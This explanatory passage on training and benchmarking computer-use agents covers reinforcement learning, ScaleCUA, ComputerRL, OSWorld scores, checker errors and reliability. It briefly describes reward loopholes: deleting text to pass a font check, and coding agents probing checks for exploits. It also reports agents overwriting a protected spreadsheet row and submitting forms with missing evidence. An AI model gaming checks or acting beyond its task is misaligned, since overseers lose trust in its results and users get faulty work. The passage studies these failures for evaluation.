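The bound describes the worst case. An agent that always recovers within k steps has an expected total error of at most about εTk, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The ability to recover therefore matters a lot, but an agent may not learn it from demonstrations. For example, it might pick the wrong month on the expense form and get a red error message. If no annotator triggered that message, the agent has no example of what to do next to imitate, although general pretraining may help it read the message and fix the date.

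Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the learner over several episodes of interaction, so that its own behaviour determines which situations it trains on. Practice in live software has the same advantage. The agent makes its own mistakes, and training reinforces the attempts that recovered from them. This works only for mistakes that occur during practice and that the agent recovers from in at least some attempts.

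### Turning a success check into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, software that can reset between attempts, and a way to score the result. It doesn't need recorded actions. The aim is to choose the model's parameters so as to maximise the expected reward:

J = Σ P(τ) × R(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its reward and P(τ) is its probability, the product of agent and computer factors given earlier.

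Lv and colleagues publish an example task and its check. The agent must apply one style change to all the text in a presentation. They mask the details, so suppose the task is to set everything in Arial. When the agent stops, the harness saves the file, and a short Python program opens it and collects the fonts from every text element on every slide. The reward is 1 if Arial is the only font found, and 0 if even one caption is still in Calibri.

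The program checks only the fonts in the final file, so an agent that deleted every text box that used another font would also earn a 1. This kind of loophole affects how agents behave later. The check also gives no credit for consulting the user, and ScaleCUA's system prompt for OSWorld tells the agent not to ask for clarification.

To learn from the rewards, the harness runs the same task several times and compares the attempts. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each attempt an advantage A, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Leaving out some safeguards, training minimises

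−Σ A × log π(a | h)

Policy-gradient training applies the imitation loss to the agent's own actions, with a weight on each step. A positive weight makes an action more likely and a negative one less likely. One safeguard limits the credit for changing an action's probability in a single update. Another penalises the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself.

Training gives every step in an attempt the same weight, so it makes a pointless click more likely if the attempt succeeded and a good opening move less likely if the attempt failed. Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel, because useful actions appear more often in successful attempts.

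Running live software is expensive, so some developers score single actions against recordings instead. Yang and colleagues point out a flaw in this method, which they call partial verifiability. In the presentation task, one person might begin by opening the master slide, which controls the style of all the others, while another might select the text on the first slide. Both routes can end with everything in Arial, and the check on the final file would accept either. But if the recording contains only the first route, a step-by-step scorer gives the second a 0, and training makes the agent less likely to choose a good action.

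The researchers distrust low scores, so they scale down the updates that make actions less likely. They also keep the penalty for moving away from the reference model, though much recent work on reinforcement learning drops this penalty. Without any practice in live software, their 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models gained 15.6 and 12.2 percentage points over their starting points on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks. These figures include the gains from imitation, so they don't isolate the effect of this part of the method.

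### ScaleCUA: generated tasks with automatic checks

ScaleCUA, a system that Lv and colleagues published in July 2026, produces tasks for an agent to attempt. It addresses the shortage of tasks that come with a way to check the result. A separate project from September 2025 has the same name, and Yang and colleagues list it as a dataset of 19,000 recorded trajectories.

Three language-model agents generate the tasks. The first reads documents about an application, explores it in a live container (an isolated copy of the software) and proposes a task with a Python check. The second reviews whether the instruction is clear and the check makes sense. The third tries the task to see whether the goal is reachable and the check responds correctly. The second and third agents send their comments back to the first for another round. The process cost about a dollar per accepted task and yielded more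 than 24,000 candidates for OSWorld, of which nearly 3,000 passed every filter.

Human experts reviewed 160 attempts and agreed with the automatic checks on 82.5% of them. On the 100 attempts that involved OSWorld-style tasks, they agreed on 78%. The checks had passed nine of those attempts that the experts judged failures and failed 13 that they judged successes. An agent can evidently still learn from rewards with this many errors, but some of its training reinforces failed attempts or discourages successful ones.

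Difficulty matters as well. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the computing time is wasted. The researchers therefore estimate the agent's success rate p on each task, update the estimate as training goes on, and sample tasks with the weight

w = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

A task that the agent completes half the time has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.61 at a success rate of 25% or 75%, and to 0.28 at 10% or 90%. About a fifth of each batch comes from outside the favoured group, so that the agent still practises other tasks. The final OSWorld score was 68.7% with this sampling method and 63.7% without it.

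Lv and colleagues also feed the agent's attempts back into the task generator. When the agent fails a task, the system finds the first step where the agent went wrong and splits the task into easier ones. When the agent succeeds at several similar tasks, the system chains them into a harder one. Adding these tasks raised the agent's OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

Training runs for up to 1,000 rounds, each with 32 tasks and eight attempts per task, for a maximum of 256,000 attempts. Each attempt can take up to 50 steps, and up to 600 virtual machines run at once. To keep this affordable, the harness drops older screenshots from the history but keeps a text record. The number of screenshots it keeps also affects success. In one task, the agent had to save a set of open blog articles as PDF files named after their titles. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts with a window of five screenshots.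 With a window of one, it forgot about the names and failed every time. It also failed every time with eight or fifteen, often because it got stuck in loops.

### ComputerRL: alternating between practice and imitation

Lai and colleagues' ComputerRL begins by training a model to imitate other AI models. The researchers assembled 8,000 tasks with checks for success and had several commercial models attempt them. For tasks that these models solved only some of the time, the researchers trained their own model on the attempts and used it to produce more. For tasks that no model could solve, they picked a model at random for each action, so that one might open a file and another edit it. This sometimes worked. The successful attempts supplied more than 180,000 steps for imitation.

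Reinforcement learning came next but stalled after a few hundred updates. The policy's entropy had fallen, meaning its probabilities were concentrated on fewer actions. Entropy is −Σ π(a | h) log π(a | h), summed over the possible actions. If one action has a probability of 0.98, there is an 85% chance that eight attempts at the same screen will all choose it. The attempts are then so similar that the policy learns little from comparing them.

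The researchers had saved the successful attempts from all phases of this practice. They picked some at random for each task and trained the model to imitate them, a step they call Entropulse. Because the attempts came from many earlier versions of the model, they included more varied solutions than the latest version would produce. Entropy rose again, and a second phase of reinforcement learning could make further progress. The table gives OSWorld success rates for one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B.

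| After this stage | All tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| Imitation of other models | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| First reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 16.1% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 45.8% | 27.2% |

The extra imitation didn't improve the overall score by itself. To test whether the final gain came only from more practice, Lai and colleagues continued reinforcement learning without the imitation step, and the rewards stayed lower.

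### What the data covers

These methods can teach an agent only about situations that its training data contains or resembles. Annotators using a claims site will record many completed forms and very few expired sessions. Automatic exploration makes the imbalance worse. Suppose each screen in an app has 20 controls and a certain setting is three particular clicks from the home screen. A program that clicks at random will reach the setting in three clicks once in 8,000 tries (20 × 20 × 20), while the home screen appears in every try.

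Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, argue that existing methods collect too many common routes and miss rare transitions between screens. Giving the exploring program definite goals helps it get further, but someone has to think of the goals. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-ReWalk*, combine random exploration with goals. Their program first explores at random, which can lead it to unusual places. A language model then looks at the screen it has reached, infers a task that a user might want to do there, and carries it out. Afterwards it writes instructions to match the recorded steps.

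Training on this data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, the grounding test with very small targets, from 20.8% to 35.1%. But the test doesn't measure whether the agent copes better with rare situations.

Fan and colleagues separate exploring a phone app from writing tasks for it. Their program first maps the app, with a node for each screen and a link for each action that leads from one screen to another. It then selects target screens, with the option of favouring rarely visited ones, and searches the map for a route between them. Permission requests and other interruptions go on the map as ordinary screens, along with the actions that dismiss them. The resulting trajectories average 14.8 steps. Sampling from the map can make rare screens appear more often in the trajectories, but only if the exploration found them.

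Reinforcement learning also leaves gaps, because the agent practises only on the tasks it receives and the screens it reaches. Before training begins, ScaleCUA removes tasks that the agent almost always or almost never completes. Its generated tasks also come from the same ten application categories as OSWorld. An audit found almost no copied tasks, so the 68.7% reflects new tasks in software that the agent had practised on. Tests such as SoftwareGym are harder because they use software deliberately left out of training.

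More varied training data seems to help agents beyond the systems it came from. When Wang and colleagues added recordings, mostly from Windows and macOS, to a collection of 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, success on the Ubuntu-based OSWorld benchmark rose from 9.8% to 18.5%. Models still did best on the kind of system their data came from.

### What the laboratories disclose

OpenCUA, ScaleCUA and ComputerRL come with detailed descriptions because their creators wanted others to build on them. The companies behind the best-known commercial agents have published much less about how they trained their early models.

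OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that supervised learning, which includes imitation, taught the model to read screens and click accurately, and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. This role for reinforcement learning fits the argument about compounding errors. The training data included public datasets, web crawls and demonstrations by human trainers. OpenAI doesn't say how much of each it used, which software the model practised on or how it calculated rewards. The card also reports that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases that called for it, but doesn't explain which part of the training produced this habit. A developer of its successor, ChatGPT agent, told an interviewer that the computer-use project went back to around 2017 and was codenamed "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's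 latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had trained Claude on only a handful of basic programs, including a text editor and a calculator, and had kept it off the internet during training as a safety precaution. The company was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other programs. The account doesn't include the number of examples or whether they were human demonstrations or the model's own attempts.

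Both accounts concern models the companies have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about how today's agents learned. They also don't list the programs and websites used in training, so an outsider who wants to test a commercial agent on unfamiliar software can't be sure that even an obscure application is new to it.

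## How often do agents complete their tasks?

When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of its tasks and people completed 72.36%. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0%. Agents do much worse on OSWorld 2.0, a set of longer tasks released in June 2026. The best agent at the time completed 20.6% of them.

### The rise on OSWorld

| Date | Agent | Tasks completed | Version of OSWorld |
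|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | 12.24% | Original |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Original |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Verified |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Verified |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | Verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | Verified |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified |

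Scores on the original OSWorld and on OSWorld-Verified are not quite comparable. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced the corrected version, and the lab now runs models itself under uniform settings. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists OpenAI's 2025 model at 31.3%, compared with the 38.1% that OpenAI reported on the original.

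Scores also depend on settings such as the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Most entries come from a single run, so small gaps are weak evidence that one agent is better. For example, Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 percentage points, or about nine tasks. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also act by writing code, has the highest official score, 90.2%.

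The August results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly older model, GPT-6 Astra, on 50 tasks selected to represent the whole set. The model scored 90.8%, including partial credit.

Agents have little room left to improve on this test, but its tasks are short, with the median task taking a person about two minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, concluded that a near-perfect score would show that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux.

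### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on them, compared with about 30 for agents on the tasks in the original version. Nearly two thirds of the new tasks need at least two applications or online services. The designers built working versions of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, to control what each site contained and check its final state.

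One task is to file a user's expense claim in ExpenseFlow, an old company portal. The agent has to read a guide to learn which account codes to use and which documents to attach. It then looks for receipts and e-tickets in the user's email and matches them to charges in a bank account. The instruction leaves out some employee details, which the agent can find in an earlier claim. While the agent works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should submit. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask about it before submitting anything.

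A language model plays the user in tasks like this and answers only from facts the designers have given it. The designers score the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it gets a partial score for passing some.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at release, completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%, which implies that it earned about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it failed to complete. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% but completed only 13.0% of tasks. Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in this comparison completed any that take longer than 163 minutes.

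### What goes wrong in long tasks

The designers found that agents could usually click and write code well enough, but more often failed because they lost track of what the task required. Some dropped constraints in the instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule. Others missed information that arrived later. In one task, the agent has to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet. While the agent is reading a request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left the existing contents intact but missed an approval.

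Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. When applying for a US student visa, some of the weaker agents found that the financial evidence was missing but submitted the form anyway. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether an agent will ask the user, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

Across five models, verification accounted for 9.8% of the agents' activity, and every model spent less than 7% on recovering from errors and repairing them. These shares are low for agents that failed most of the tasks. In the expense task, Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the right evidence but submitted a claim with errors in the daily allowances and attachments.

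Agents also fail for reasons other than task length. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents. For example, one booking site has a pop-up that keeps moving. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 122 failures on five older benchmarks. Errors in planning and checking outnumbered errors in carrying out actions, including misplaced clicks. Inaccurate clicks were more prominent in the original OSWorld study, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents can still struggle with precise actions.

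If lost information and missing checks cause many of these failures, a better harness should help even when the model stays the same. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three copies of a model. One keeps a record of the task and assigns the next step, another carries it out, and a third checks the result but cannot change it. Only results that pass this check go into the record as complete. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine. The new version could also use a command line, so the checking may not explain the whole gain. On a subset of 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3%.

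The harness in *Pack Light, CarryOn* (Lu, McAuley and Zhang, 2026) replaces old screenshots and actions in the agent's memory with short records of finished work, such as where a document is and what the agent has already done to it. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate rose from 15.7% to 19.4%, a gain of four tasks, while the average cost per task fell from $36.80 to $23.60. On 40 of the tasks, ordinary summaries reduced completion from 22.5% to 15.0%, while the new method left it at 22.5%.

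### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a small chance of error matters over hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one error is enough to ruin the task. The chance of completing a task with n steps is then

P = pⁿ

With p = 0.99, the agent completes a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 318-step task 4% of the time.

This formula fits some of the results well. When Claude Opus 4.7 sent one action at a time, it averaged 318 steps and completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0, which corresponds to p = 0.9938. At the same rate, an agent would complete 83% of 30-step tasks, and the leading models in the study scored between 79% and 83% on the original OSWorld.

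But the fit is partly luck, as results for Claude Opus 4.8 show. When it sent one action at a time, it averaged 190 actions per task and completed 18.5% of tasks. When it could send several at once, it averaged 482 actions and completed 20.6%. If every action carried the same independent risk of failure, the extra actions would have reduced its completion rate to about 1.4%.

One reason is that agents can recover from many mistakes, such as opening the wrong menu. Another is that errors tend to occur together. An agent that misreads the rule about hotel receipts may enter all six wrongly because of that one reasoning mistake.

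Tasks also differ in difficulty, which an average per-step success rate hides. Suppose an agent has a per-step success rate of 99.9% on half its tasks and 98% on the other half, and every task has 318 steps. It will complete about 73% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, for an overall rate of 36%. Putting the average per-step rate, 98.95%, into the formula would predict only 3.5%. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide on its own, and matters less than how many decisions the agent has to get right and whether it notices its bad ones.

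### Results since June 2026

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly. The table combines figures from Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, and from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original release, June |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Best entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
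| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |

These scores don't give a reliable ranking. The developers changed some tasks and their grading in August, and companies have used different parts of the benchmark since then. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at its highest reasoning setting, once at 44.3% and once at 31.4%, without explaining the difference. Both figures are well above the best result in June, but at either one the agent leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished.

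Snorkel AI reports results for the newest models on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 passes 46.9%. Only about a third of the public tasks depend mainly on graphical software, so the scores reflect programming and file handling as much as work on a screen.

### Can the scores be trusted?

An agent's score depends on the program that checks the result, and this program can be wrong. Dong and colleagues took 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed all of them, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 22%.

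In 16 of the 23 cases, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected its answer. One WebArena task was about the ten most popular posts in a books forum. The agent correctly listed the five that recommended a single book, but the checker marked it as a failure. The other seven tasks were impossible. For example, an OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

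On OSWorld alone, the checkers rejected valid work in eight of 57 failures, or 14%. If that share applied to every agent, an agent with a recorded score of 20% would actually have completed about 31% of the tasks, and one with a score of 85% would have completed about 87%. The share is probably higher for strong agents, because they genuinely fail less often while the faulty checks stay the same.

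Other audits also found mistakes in OSWorld's verdicts. In *VeriCUA* (2026), an AI system re-examined recorded attempts and disagreed with the official verdict on 57 of those from OSWorld. A separate review found that the official verdict was wrong in 37 of those. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) traced wrongly rejected attempts to ambiguous instructions and to solutions that the checking script didn't anticipate. For example, one agent added a spreadsheet column as column D, but the script looked only at column C.

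A checker can also give credit for unfinished work. Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so their results can't show how often this happens. *Agentic Reward Modeling* reports a manual review of every attempt that the OSWorld-Verified scripts had passed in its tests, and the review found no false successes. This is good evidence for those scripts, but other checks are less reliable, including those that ScaleCUA generated automatically.

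Longer tasks give an agent more ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checker looks only at the places along the way, a driving route could pass. OSWorld 2.0 searched for such loopholes by inspecting agents' attempts and having coding agents try to exploit the checks. Two people also completed each task before it was accepted.

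### When users choose the tasks

A benchmark covers only the tasks its designers thought of, however accurately it checks the results. In *Computer Agent Arena*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let users supply their own tasks. A user sets up a computer and writes an instruction, and two anonymous agents attempt it on identical machines. The user watches both recordings, then says whether each agent succeeded and which did better.

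The researchers kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents and turned them into ratings, as in chess. If one agent's rating is d points higher than another's, the model predicts that users will prefer it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a rating of 1167, and OpenAI's Operator came fourth with 1064. The 103-point gap implies that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to Operator about 64% of the time.

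Ranking the agents by users' verdicts gives a different order from the one on OSWorld. The table compares those verdicts with official OSWorld-Verified scores from 2025, which were measured with a limit of 100 steps.

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified score | Attempts that users judged correct | Rank among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | 59.9% | 41.8% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | 52.0% | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 52.3% | 2 |
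| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% | 38.5% | 6 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 30.5% | 37.4% | 4 |

CoAct-1, which can write code and call other tools as well as use the screen, had by far the highest OSWorld score in this group, but users ranked it below three of the other four agents. Its exact rank is uncertain because it had only 110 votes. Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong one or used it badly on users' tasks.

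The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. When the researchers divided 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't, the agents ranked differently on the two groups. Correctness influenced users' votes most, but they also gave credit to agents that fixed their own mistakes or asked a useful question. All of these agents are now old, but the reversals are still a reason to test an agent on the work it will do before relying on its ranking.

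### Speed and cost

Speed and cost are no longer much of a problem for agents on OSWorld's short tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran agents on identical virtual machines and found that GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, took an average of 90 seconds per task. At a very high setting, it scored 91.6%, took 127 seconds and cost $0.71 per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a low setting, matched that score in about the same time for $0.11. These times are close to the roughly two minutes a person needs.

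Long tasks cost more. GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 75.0% on a selection of tasks from OSWorld 2.0, taking about 15 minutes and costing $7.39 per task. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% at around 40 minutes per task, using a different selection and simulated delays. Both times are well below the human median of 1.6 hours, but the agent often leaves part of the work missing or wrong, which someone then has to find and fix.

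Among the models tested at release, the cost per completed task (the average cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate) was about $350 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $196 for GPT-5.5. It was only $52 for MiniMax M3, but that model completed fewer than one task in twenty. A cheap agent can therefore be poor value if most of its attempts need checking and repair.

Step limits also favour some agents over others. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached a partial score of 46.7% within 150 steps and 49.5% within 500, while Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.3% to 49.1%.

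More reasoning can save time. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, its score on OSWorld rose from 33.6% to 57.6%, and its average time fell from 492 seconds to 268. At the low setting, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering text in a spreadsheet with keyboard shortcuts. But the same change doubled Gemini 3.8 Flash's time without improving its score.

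Sending several actions at once also saves time. GPT-6 Astra, at a high reasoning setting, averaged 127 seconds per task this way and 183 seconds when it had to send them one at a time. Its score was the same in both cases.

A faster connection to the computer made GPT-6 Astra slower. When the researchers cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to less than 30 milliseconds, the agent's average time rose from 90 seconds to 99. Screenshots now arrived before the software had finished responding. In one case the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and asked for another, which came 5.8 seconds later and showed the dialog open. The researchers say models don't know how long to wait because they haven't trained on computers that return screenshots at different speeds.

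## Why does an agent fail a task it has already completed?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran the same agent ten times on each of their OSWorld tasks. The agent, GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten attempts. On about 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, although the model, the instruction and the starting state of the computer stayed the same.

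Several things can still differ between attempts. The model usually samples its actions at random, and the software may respond more slowly one time than another. The agent may also interpret an ambiguous instruction differently each time, or recover from a mistake in one attempt but not in the next.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

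pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Researchers calculate these for each task and then average over all the tasks. With six successes in ten attempts, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts. Twenty of these contain only successes and four contain only failures, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.17, and pass@3 is 116/120, or 0.97.

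Both formulas need separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows that if the unit tests from a single attempt are used instead, the score depends on how many tests there are. Two coding agents that each pass 40% of their tests get different pass@5 scores, 0.976 for the one with ten tests and 1.000 for the one with five.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose both average 60%, but Agent A always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while Agent B has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task.

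| | One attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.936 | 0.216 |

Agent B is more useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as programmers often can. Agent A is better for filing expense claims, because a failed attempt may leave a wrong claim in the queue.

Real agents fall between the two. GPT-5 scored 0.576 for succeeding on one attempt and 0.454 for succeeding on all three. If every task had the same odds of success and the attempts were independent, the second score would be 0.576³, or 0.19, so GPT-5 is much closer to Agent A. After one success on a task, GPT-5 had a 79% chance (0.454 / 0.576) of succeeding on both of the next two attempts. The equivalent figure was 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

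### Repeated runs of newer models

The largest repeated test of late-2026 models uses tool calls instead of a screen. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the company's records afterwards for missing, wrong or extra changes.

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts | Chance of 19 more successes after one |
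|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Kimi-K3 trails Claude Opus 5 by nine percentage points on a single attempt and by 30 points over twenty attempts. Qwen3.8-27B resembles Agent B, since it completed 89% of the tasks at least once. Some of the inconsistency may have come from the simulated user the agents talked to, whose replies could vary.

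The newest results for screen agents are mostly averages. Aggarwal and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% on OSWorld over five runs, give or take 1.8 points. If that score were a plain success rate, pass^5 (the share of tasks completed in all five attempts) could be anywhere from 62%, if every task had the same chance of success, to 91%, if the same tasks succeeded every time.

An agent's average score can stay the same between runs while its results on many individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but its result changed on 17.3% of them, or about 48 tasks, half in each direction. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, advises caution in interpreting single outcomes of long runs. Among its results, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 14 of 14 tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of 14,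 a gap that another run could easily close.

### Removing the randomness

The most obvious possible cause is that the agent samples its actions randomly from its policy. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. They also used batch-invariant inference, which prevents other requests on the same server from slightly changing the model's calculations.

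In a further test, the model wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then received that plan in every attempt. The table shows pass^3 for three small models.

| Model | Normal | No randomness | No randomness and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

Removing the randomness helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 but hurt Qwen. The researchers suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the software behaves differently. The fixed plan reversed Qwen's loss, barely helped OpenCUA and erased most of UI-TARS-1.5's gain. A plan written before the first click can easily be wrong, and the agent then follows the same bad plan every time.

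Even with randomness in the model's choices turned off, OpenCUA completed 25.9% of tasks on a single attempt but only 18.0% on all three attempts. These figures imply that it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for between 12% and 24% of tasks. If the model's choices were truly fixed, two attempts at the same task could diverge only after the agent saw something different on screen, such as a page that was still loading.

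### Changing the wallpaper

The same researchers then made two altered versions of the desktop, with changes that should not affect any task. Both had different icons, a larger or smaller mouse pointer, another time zone, and the dock (the bar of application icons) at the bottom or right of the screen instead of the left. One also had new wallpaper. The researchers compared three attempts on the normal desktop with one attempt each on the normal desktop and the two altered versions.

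Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.612 to 0.557 on pass^3, a net loss of 20 tasks that it had completed every time. GPT-5 fell from 0.454 to 0.416, which could be chance. Kimi K2.5 hardly changed, from 0.357 to 0.355, but it had less reliability to lose because it was already inconsistent on the normal desktop.

Moving the dock to the right doesn't change the user's task, but it changes the first screenshot and therefore the history h, so π(a | h) can assign different probabilities from the first step. Some of the icons the agent may need to click have also moved. The experiment altered several features at once, so it can't show whether the wallpaper mattered. The effect is modest, but nobody designed these changes to mislead the agent, as the author of a hostile web page might.

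### Unclear instructions

An ambiguous task makes an agent unreliable when the agent interprets it differently from one run to the next. One OSWorld task is to add a "note" to a slide, and the checking script looks for speaker notes. If an agent always adds a comment instead, it fails every time. If it sometimes adds speaker notes, its results vary even though it carries out both interpretations correctly.

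Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried three remedies. First, GPT-5 rewrote the instructions to spell out what the script would check. Second, the agent worked from the original instruction but could retry up to five times, knowing only that it had failed. Third, it could retry with feedback from a simulated user who explained what was wrong. The table gives pass^3, where each of the three attempts includes any retries.

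| Model | Original | Clearer instruction | Retry without explanation | Retry with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.496 | 0.634 |

GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt at a clearer instruction than with several blind retries. Feedback worked best for all three models. When GPT-5 was told to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", it changed the default in the open document. The simulated user explained that the setting should apply to all future documents, and GPT-5 then found the right menu.

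These gains are probably larger than real users would see, because both the rewritten instructions and the feedback drew on the checking script, which a real user doesn't have. In one task, the user wants the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but a faulty script accepts only a document with exactly three items. The "clarified" instruction asks for three, and the agent went from zero successes in three attempts to three in three, even though the user still needed five addresses.

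In another case, the instruction was to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so. The script checked a different setting, the delay before the computer counts as idle. The feedback included that setting's name and required value, which is closer to supplying the answer than to clearing up an ambiguity.

The researchers checked for clarifications that distorted a task and corrected 25 of the 361 by hand. Twenty had made the task impossible, including one that asked the agent to darken a picture the user wanted brighter. Five had made it too easy, including one that contained the web address the agent was supposed to find. These corrections reduce the problem but don't remove it. Still, users know whether they want a comment or speaker notes, so an agent could get part of this benefit by asking them, without seeing any script.

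### Learning from earlier attempts

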